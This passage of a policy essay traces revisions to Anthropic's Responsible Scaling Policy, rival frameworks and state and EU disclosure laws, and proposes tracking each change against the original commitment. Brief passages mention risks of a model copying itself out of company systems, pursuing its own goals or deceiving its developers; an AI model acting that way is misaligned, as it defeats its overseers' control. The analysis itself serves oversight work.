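Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model, one that could dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. The second is when all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither commitment applies when the race is close and a competitor with such a model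 can't make a strong safety argument.

Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, a freedom it already had. The current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposes a general halt to AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and writes that it hopes to formalise them over time. Anthropic can therefore act more strictly than its written policy requires, but it can also end the pause without revising that policy, unless it formalises the pause first.

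### Defining the next level in advance

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A promise like this makes a company decide what counts as too dangerous before it has a finished product it wants to sell.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the same day that the policy still had no public definition of ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which redefined ASLs as groups of safeguards. Anthropic later added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this, but replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model nearing those thresholds.

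The larger dispute was over whether Anthropic had made the change quietly. The company noted that it publishes old versions of the policy with descriptions of the major changes, and that it cannot alter the policy at will because the board has to approve each revision. Obsolete corrected its article to say that a redline, a marked-up comparison of two versions, did discuss the change. But Obsolete still argued that Anthropic should separate clarifications from broken promises and flag any change important enough to involve the Trust.

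Anthropic's own documents support part of each account. In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic said it had decided not to keep the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. But its web page summarising revisions described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment without saying that Anthropic had dropped the old one. The spokesperson had also pointed to October 2024, while the changelog records the decision under March 2025, which suggests that the history is hard to follow even inside the company.

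Version 3.0 went further by describing safeguards only for the next level, where earlier versions covered the next two, according to GovAI. Anthropic argues that a list of specific controls for future models is too rigid, and that developers should instead have to make a convincing argument for safety when the time comes. That is sensible if nobody knows which controls will work, but it leaves more of the standard to be settled when the company is under commercial pressure.

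### How often Anthropic tests its models

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's framework required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

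When it announced version 2.0, Anthropic also admitted that it had not fully met the requirements of the first version. One round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the required buffer, which meant showing that a model would still be safe if effective compute grew sixfold. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

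In the new version, Anthropic removed two of these problems by changing the rules. It doubled the testing interval it had missed by three days and dropped the sixfold buffer it had been unable to establish. It had a fair case for both changes, since rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities and nobody could yet calculate a reliable buffer. But an organisation that relaxes each requirement it fails to meet will always look compliant, even if it has good reasons for each change. NASA officials also had engineering reasons for repeatedly accepting more damage to the shuttle's seals.

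Version 3.0 has no compute trigger. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

How much this loosens the schedule depends on the pace of progress. In version 2.0, Anthropic estimated that effective compute for the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year. At that rate it quadruples in a little under five months, so a six-month limit is not much looser than the old trigger. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would quadruple about every ten weeks and grow 35-fold in six months. A fixed interval therefore allows more change between reports when models are changing faster, and the extra analyses then have to cover that change.

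The baseline for those extra analyses also moves. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to report on an internal model if it posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Under version 3.4, Anthropic compares the model with all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Each published analysis therefore raises the level of risk that a later model must exceed to require another, much as each clearance of a medical device resets the comparison for later changes. The regular Risk Reports limit how long a series of small increases could go unexamined.

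### Protecting models from theft

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without the developer's safeguards. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against large-scale attacks and distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers, reasoning that these models were not yet dangerous enough to need it. Anthropic also noted in its post on version 2.0 that the original policy had covered "containment", which includes stopping a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, while the new one covered only security.

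Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework is the clearest case of a small revision that weakened a commitment. The ASL-3 security standard had previously covered theft by all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. It called this a minor revision and made it on 14 May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model to which the standard applied.

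It reasoned that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make biological weapons. They were more likely to get one by tricking the public version than by having an employee steal the model, and few employees could manage the theft anyway. This is a plausible account of the most likely route, but it is less reassuring about the worst case, because one successful theft would remove the safeguards for good.

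Version 3.0 kept the ASL-3 protections as a firm commitment but moved a more demanding standard into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. That standard, Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, should stop even states from stealing a model. GovAI points out that Anthropic lowered none of the protections already in place. Anthropic instead gave up a commitment about future protections, a change outsiders are less likely to notice until those protections would have been due.

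### Outside review

Outside review, by contrast, has grown stronger. Version 2.0 added input from external experts, and version 3.0 introduced public reviews of Risk Reports by independent organisations. Anthropic must arrange such a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. Version 3.2 reduced Anthropic's control by letting the Trust request a review and requiring the Trust's approval of the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction.

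Some of the company's internal checks became looser over the same months. Version 3.0 called for "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report, but the current text calls only for Anthropic to solicit internal feedback. All staff with regular clearance were to see the unredacted reports, but now the minimum is 200 employees. Neither change would worry many readers by itself, and Anthropic attributes the second to its growth and the sensitivity of the material.

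METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the August 2026 Risk Report with access to the private version. The minimum rule did not require a review, because Anthropic had not concluded at the time that any model was highly capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

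Readers have little chance of settling this question themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say which of its conclusions depended on the redacted material.

### Thresholds that kept moving

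A commitment to act at a threshold can change without anyone touching the commitment, because the threshold itself can move. Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research more often than any of the five commitments:

| Version | Anthropic crosses the threshold if |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | A model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, or a year brings two years of average 2018–2024 progress |
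| 2.1 | The same two conditions, now as separate thresholds |
| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | As in 3.0, with a clarification that "progress" means the abilities of AI, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | Models could replace all of its researchers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as without AI's help, probably because of automation, and likely to accelerate further |

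The easiest condition for a model to meet was being able to do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it, but that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the condition in version 3.0, along with the requirement to explain how it had addressed the risk that such a model might pursue its own goals. Anthropic had already started publishing reports on that risk voluntarily, and the new Risk Reports cover it.

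The July revision also raised the threshold. Anthropic now compares progress with both the pace it would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help, rather than with average progress from 2018 to 2024. Steady or slowing progress no longer counts, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize".

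The revision took effect on 8 July, one week before the cut-off date for the August report. The result was close, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

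The revisions did not keep Anthropic from reaching the threshold. On 10 November, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say which future models it meant. The change in the pause commitment now has practical consequences. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to have the required safeguards in place, pause, or invoke its exception. Under the current one, it has to carry out a list of plans, such as ambitious security research, detailed logging of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour.

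Other threshold changes are harder to classify. In version 3.0, the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons applied to AI that could significantly help a well-supported team cause far more damage than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the AI must be able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19. A model that greatly helped such a team but couldn't replace a specialist of that rank might have crossed only the old threshold, while one that could replace the specialist for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross only the new one. There is no common unit for weighing the two changes against each other, so the revision can't simply be called stronger or weaker.

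### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that safety depends on every leading developer. If it paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It conceded that this had not yet happened. According to GovAI, another reason was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

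GovAI's two reviewers disliked the new version at first, mostly because a company without a pause commitment is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They later became more positive. They thought Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option because it was honest about what the company would do.

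They also gave weight to what Anthropic had added. The Risk Reports cover models the company uses only internally and explain why it decided to go ahead, which no other developer did in a structured way. Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps completed or altered goals in their original wording, so readers can check results against the original goals. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards had met the goal set in February, almost three months early.

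The reviewers remained worried that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They thought it could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of safety spending, and should push harder for regulation if it believes companies cannot solve the problem alone. They also noted that Anthropic had dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy's list of risks without explanation.

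Some critics lost trust in Anthropic because it had let people believe the pause commitment was binding. Anthropic can fairly reply that the published text included the exception, but it put the commitment in the opening line and the exception in a footnote, and few readers give the two equal weight. The honesty argument is a good defence of the 2026 decision, but it also implies that the earlier versions were misleading about what the company would do.

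### OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to 2025

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk and allowed release only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the four ratings with two thresholds, high and critical, stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and added self-improving AI as a separate area. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledged the adjustment.

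Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In February 2025 it added recommended security levels and an approach to AI that deceives its developers, but said its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

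Like Anthropic's, both frameworks therefore expanded to cover new risks and procedures while their central commitments became more conditional. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. This creates a moving baseline across the industry, because if each developer may relax its standards when another does, one company's small relaxation can justify the next company's, and none of them has to compare itself with its own first version. GovAI raised a similar concern that other companies might use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

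### Many small weakenings or a few large ones

Anthropic weakened its commitments most in a few openly announced steps. Five of the seven entries marked "weaker" in the table of commitments belong to version 2.0, which the company called a significant update, or version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. A comparison with the previous version is enough to show that version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment, so no cumulative assessment is needed to see it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called this the biggest change. However, the count depends on which commitments the table includes, and a table about transparency would contain mostly improvements.

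Small changes did more damage to definitions and exceptions, such as which insiders count and when automated research becomes dangerous. Most came with at least a plausible reason, and several corrected real ambiguities. They are also the changes readers are most likely to skip.

The two patterns are connected in the case of the pause. GovAI's reviewers were less concerned than others about its removal because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and because the exception had already made the commitment conditional. The commitment was conditional by version 2.2, but the exception had been far narrower in 2023. A 2024 footnote, which Anthropic left off its list of notable changes, widened the exception enough to matter and so made the 2026 change look smaller. Since version 1.0, Anthropic has gone from a pause it could set aside only in an extreme emergency to one that applies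 only in particular competitive situations.

Anthropic now reports some of the cumulative change itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section that brings together the policy revisions made from April to July, since the previous report in February. The section starts from version 3.0, by which point the pause commitment had already been removed.

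## Judging an AI framework revision against the original commitment

Three US states and the European Union require developers to give some explanation when they change a frontier safety framework, but none requires a comparison with the original version. Anthropic could therefore start its August 2026 summary of policy changes from the February version instead of an earlier one.

### What the rules require when a framework changes

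California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" (the law does not define "material") must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification within 30 days".

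The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) imposes the same duty from 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as following one template.

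In all three states, the developer has to justify "that modification", so each material change is justified separately. A developer that makes three material modifications must give three justifications but need not explain their combined effect. A change that is not material needs no justification. The wording leaves room to argue that several small changes together amount to a material one, but none of the laws makes this explicit, whereas the FDA tells device manufacturers to consider the cumulative effect of individual changes. The provisions on frameworks also do not require developers to keep old versions online, so a reader who wanted to add up the changes might not have the earlier texts.

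Crossing the threshold also has smaller consequences for an AI developer than for a nuclear plant operator. The operator has to wait for the regulator's approval if it classes a change as more than minimal, while a developer that classes a change as material only has to explain it, and may do so up to 30 days afterwards.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires a changelog for every update, however small, "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and date. The developer must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. The Code does not require anyone to work out the total change since the first version, though an official with a complete set of changelogs could do so,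 much as the US nuclear regulator could from operators' summaries.

It does require developers to reassess the whole framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. They have to consider whether the framework suits the risks of their current models and of those they expect over the next year. They must also list any failures to follow it "since the last Framework assessment", so the list starts afresh each time. The framework must also be at least "state-of-the-art". This is potentially the best protection against drift in the four sets of rules, because it is a standard outside the developer's own text. That standard could still fall if all the leading developers weakened the same commitment, depending on how the AI Office interprets the term.

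Illinois adds an annual independent audit. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have technical expertise and may not have a financial interest in the developer. But the audit covers only "compliance with the requirements of this Section", so an auditor could check that the developer had published a justification for each material change without considering how far the framework had moved from the original. An analysis by the California Assembly describes an earlier version of that state's bill that required annual outside audits of compliance from 2030, but the framework section that became law doesn't require any.

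### Enforcing the current text

These laws bind a developer to its current framework, but not to its earlier promises. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a developer has promised to test its models every three months and expects to miss the next deadline. Testing late would break the law, but the developer can comply by first changing the interval to six months and publishing a justification.

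The California Legislature also prohibited materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The prohibition might cover a company that presented a serious weakening of its framework as a clarification. It would be harder to apply to a company that made ten small changes and described each one accurately.

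The best-known promises may also be in a different document from the one the law regulates. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would use separate documents to meet legal requirements that went beyond or differed from the policy. GovAI notes that the company has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. If the law applies to that framework rather than to the policy, Anthropic may be able to revise the policy without having to give a statutory justification.

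### A record with two comparisons

A developer could instead compare each revision with both the previous version and the original. The method below is inferred from the rules for aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants, and none of the AI rules above requires it. Some parts already exist. Anthropic keeps old versions and a changelog, and the online publication Obsolete has asked the company to separate clarifications from broken promises. GovAI compared the first version's exception to the pause commitment with the wider exception in the second.

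Anthropic's policy has a fixed baseline for one safeguard. Under version 3.0, the filters that block dangerous requests must be at least as robust as the company's "initial Constitutional Classifiers", the first system of this kind that it used. Anthropic therefore has to compare every replacement with that first system. The same passage sets no such baseline for security against theft, where Anthropic commits only to "maintain or improve on" the existing protections.

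The record would begin by quoting each original commitment. Whoever compiles it should split each commitment into the parts that can change separately: the trigger, the action, the deadline and any exceptions. Otherwise they may mark a commitment as unchanged because its main sentence is the same, and miss a wider exception in a footnote. If a commitment first appears in a later version, that version would serve as the original, as version 3.0 would for Anthropic's Risk Reports.

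Each new version would get two entries for every commitment, one for the change from the previous version and one for the change from the original. Each entry could be labeled "stronger", "weaker", "unchanged", "unclear" or "moved". If a commitment has moved to another document, the entry should also show whether it is still binding. The current requirement and the developer's reason for the change would appear next to the labels.

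Stronger protection against one risk should not offset weaker protection against another. Version 3.0 introduced outside reviews of some Risk Reports, but these don't make a model harder to steal, so the comparison should list outside review and model security separately. Changes to the same commitment can offset each other. If a developer lengthens a testing interval from three months to six and later restores it, the comparison with the original should show no change.

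As with the FDA's test for medical devices, the cumulative comparison would determine when a revision needs more attention, but the record would not block any revision. If a commitment had become weaker than the baseline, the developer would have to justify the whole difference, not just the latest step. For the most important commitments, such as when to pause, the developer could also ask for an outside review before the revision took effect.

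### What would reset the baseline

A new baseline should require an outside review of the whole framework. The reviewers would examine all the changes since the last baseline together, judge whether the result was adequate for the developer's current models, and publish their conclusions. After that, the developer would have to justify only later changes. The comparison with the first version would stay in the record permanently, because even careful reviewers can accept a small loss of safety at each new baseline, and those losses can add up.

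Anthropic already has suitable criteria for choosing such reviewers, although it wrote them for Risk Reports. Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, have good reasons to be candid, and have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic also notes in its policy that no well-established organisations do this work yet. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could help by promising to work with such organisations, which would show them there is demand.

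Board approval, a comprehensive rewrite and a compliance check might each look like a reset, but none should count as one. Approval by the company's own board is not an outside review, and a comprehensive rewrite is a reason to make a cumulative comparison. Anthropic commissions an outside check, roughly once a year, of whether it has followed its main procedures, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The Illinois audit has the same limitation, so a developer could pass a compliance check every year while its framework became steadily weaker.

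### One commitment in the record

The interval between tests is a good example because it is partly numerical. Anthropic lengthened it from three months to six in version 2.0, then dropped the fourfold compute trigger in version 3.0, when it introduced Risk Reports.

Measured in months alone, the longest interval between tests in version 3.0 is the same as in version 2.2 but twice as long as in version 1.0, so the result depends on which earlier version is used for comparison. This measure leaves out the compute trigger, which can be included by estimating how much effective compute could grow between two tests. At the 35-fold yearly growth that Anthropic estimated in 2024, effective compute grows about 2.4-fold in three months (35^¼) and 5.9-fold in six (35^½), so the fourfold trigger comes before the six-month limit.

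| Version | What ends the longest gap | Growth during that gap | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Three months | 2.4-fold | – | – |
| 2.0 (2024) | Fourfold growth | 4-fold | Weaker, 1.6 times as much | Weaker, 1.6 times as much |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Fourfold growth | 4-fold | Unchanged | Weaker, 1.6 times as much |
| 3.0 (2026) | Six months | 5.9-fold | Weaker, 1.5 times as much | Weaker, 2.4 times as much |

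Suppose a revision counts as minor if it less than doubles the growth allowed between tests, a threshold no developer uses. The 2024 and 2026 revisions would each be minor compared with the version before. But the 2026 revision would not be minor compared with the original, because it allows 2.4 times as much growth between tests.

The calculation for version 3.0 is a worst case, because the extra analyses that Anthropic must publish between Risk Reports could make the gap much shorter. But Anthropic judges what is significant enough to require one, whereas the old trigger was a number. Risk Reports also cover more than the old tests did, and the record should list that improvement separately.

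Comparing the reasons given for each change is also useful. Anthropic's complaint that frequent tests were less thorough may justify the longer interval of 2024, but it doesn't explain why the compute trigger disappeared in 2026. The changelog does not help, because its entry for version 3.0, the largest revision, is two sentences and a link to a summary. A record organised by commitment would have required a reason for removing the trigger.

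### Objections to a fixed baseline

Critics of a fixed baseline can point out that the original commitment may have been wrong. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Version 2.0 instead required further tests for such models. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the dangers, and that it now believed these models did not need the stricter safeguards. An organisation that could never make such a correction would have to keep following its early guesses. GovAI argues that frameworks have to evolve as models do, and that the industry should not settle on one approach too early.

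The record allows for this because "weaker" describes the direction of a change, not its merit. A reader would see that the old threshold had gone, read the reason and decide whether it was convincing. A first version that was too lenient is a more serious problem, since a developer could match it perfectly and still be unsafe. The Nimrod aircraft, for example, had a dangerous hot-air duct from the start. A comparison with the original therefore has to accompany, not replace, a check against current risks like the one in the EU Code.

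A more serious problem is that a fixed baseline could penalize developers for making ambitious commitments. Suppose one developer promises to test every month and later changes this to every two months, while another has promised from the start to test every six months. The first developer's commitment would be judged "weaker" and the second's "unchanged", although the first still tests three times as often. A company that foresees this will promise less. Anthropic believes that its earlier policies were useful partly because public commitments pushed teams to do difficult work, so more cautious promises would lose some of that benefit.

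Printing the current requirement next to each label would help readers see which developer tests more often. Developers can also keep firm commitments separate from ambitious goals, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it, and it could apply the same rule to its commitments. Neither measure removes the incentive to promise less, and New York's penalties for breaking a framework add to that incentive. How much this matters depends on whether ambitious promises change what companies do.

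Comparing each revision with both the previous version and the original commitment protects an AI developer that improves on its original promise, which the US nuclear rule for radiation doses does not do. If a developer strengthens a commitment and later returns to the original, the record would show a weakening from the previous version but no change from the first. The developer would have to explain the weakening, but would not appear to have broken its original promise.

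Developers can also argue that AI changes too fast for a method borrowed from power plants. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years, and by the third year some of the original text was about models that few people still used. This pace justifies holding outside reviews often and marking some commitments as expired, but it doesn't justify going without a record, because frequent revisions also give small changes more chances to add up. The work would be modest, since comparing eight revisions on five commitments takes 40 pairs of entries. The rules themselves may also need regular revision. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement from the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter, which recommends reviewing the chapter on a regular schedule, such as every two years.

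Faster progress may make a commitment less protective even if nobody changes its wording, because the models become more capable. The record would show no change, so only an assessment of the models themselves would reveal the problem.

Another difficulty is that most commitments are words, and words cannot be measured like radiation doses. One way round this is to apply the old and new texts to the same concrete cases and see whether the developer's duties differ. Anthropic's security standard for protecting models from theft by insiders can be treated this way:

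| Who tries to steal the model | Did versions 2.0 and 2.1 require protection? | Did version 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| An unsophisticated employee acting alone | Yes | Yes |
| A sophisticated employee acting alone | Yes | No |
| An unsophisticated employee working for a state | Yes | No |
| A highly sophisticated employee working for a state | No | No |

In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to "maintain or improve on" protections it had introduced under the narrower standard. That promise is no weaker than version 2.2 in any of the four cases, but it may be weaker than version 2.0 in two of them.

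The count does not measure risk, because the cases are not equally likely and someone who chose different ones would get a different count. To limit this problem, outsiders could choose the cases before a revision appears, and several people could apply the texts separately and publish any disagreements. Frequent disagreements about what a commitment required would also be useful to know about, because the developer's staff might disagree about it too.

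Finally, a developer can object that no regulator approved its baseline, whereas a regulator approved the one for each nuclear plant. Anthropic also says it always meant its policy to be "a living document". Under the new laws, developers in California, New York and Illinois publish their frameworks, and those that follow the EU Code give theirs to the AI Office, but no developer needs a regulator's approval before using its framework.

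The case for comparing a revision with the first version therefore rests on that version's influence. Other companies adopted similar frameworks, which according to GovAI became a foundation for AI regulation in California, New York and the EU. The California Legislature cited the major developers' voluntary frameworks as an established industry practice when it passed its law. People who relied on the early promises have a reasonable claim to know what became of them. That claim supports a duty to disclose and explain changes, but it is a much weaker argument for forbidding them, because a ban would require someone with the authority to decide that the original level of protection was right.

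A regulator could require the record without approving any framework. New York may be the easiest place to start because its financial regulator may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The regulator could ask developers to keep every version online and to include a comparison with the first version in each justification. It would also have to decide which version counts as the first for a developer that published its framework before the law took effect. If it chose the version in force on 1 January 2027, the comparison would omit every earlier change.
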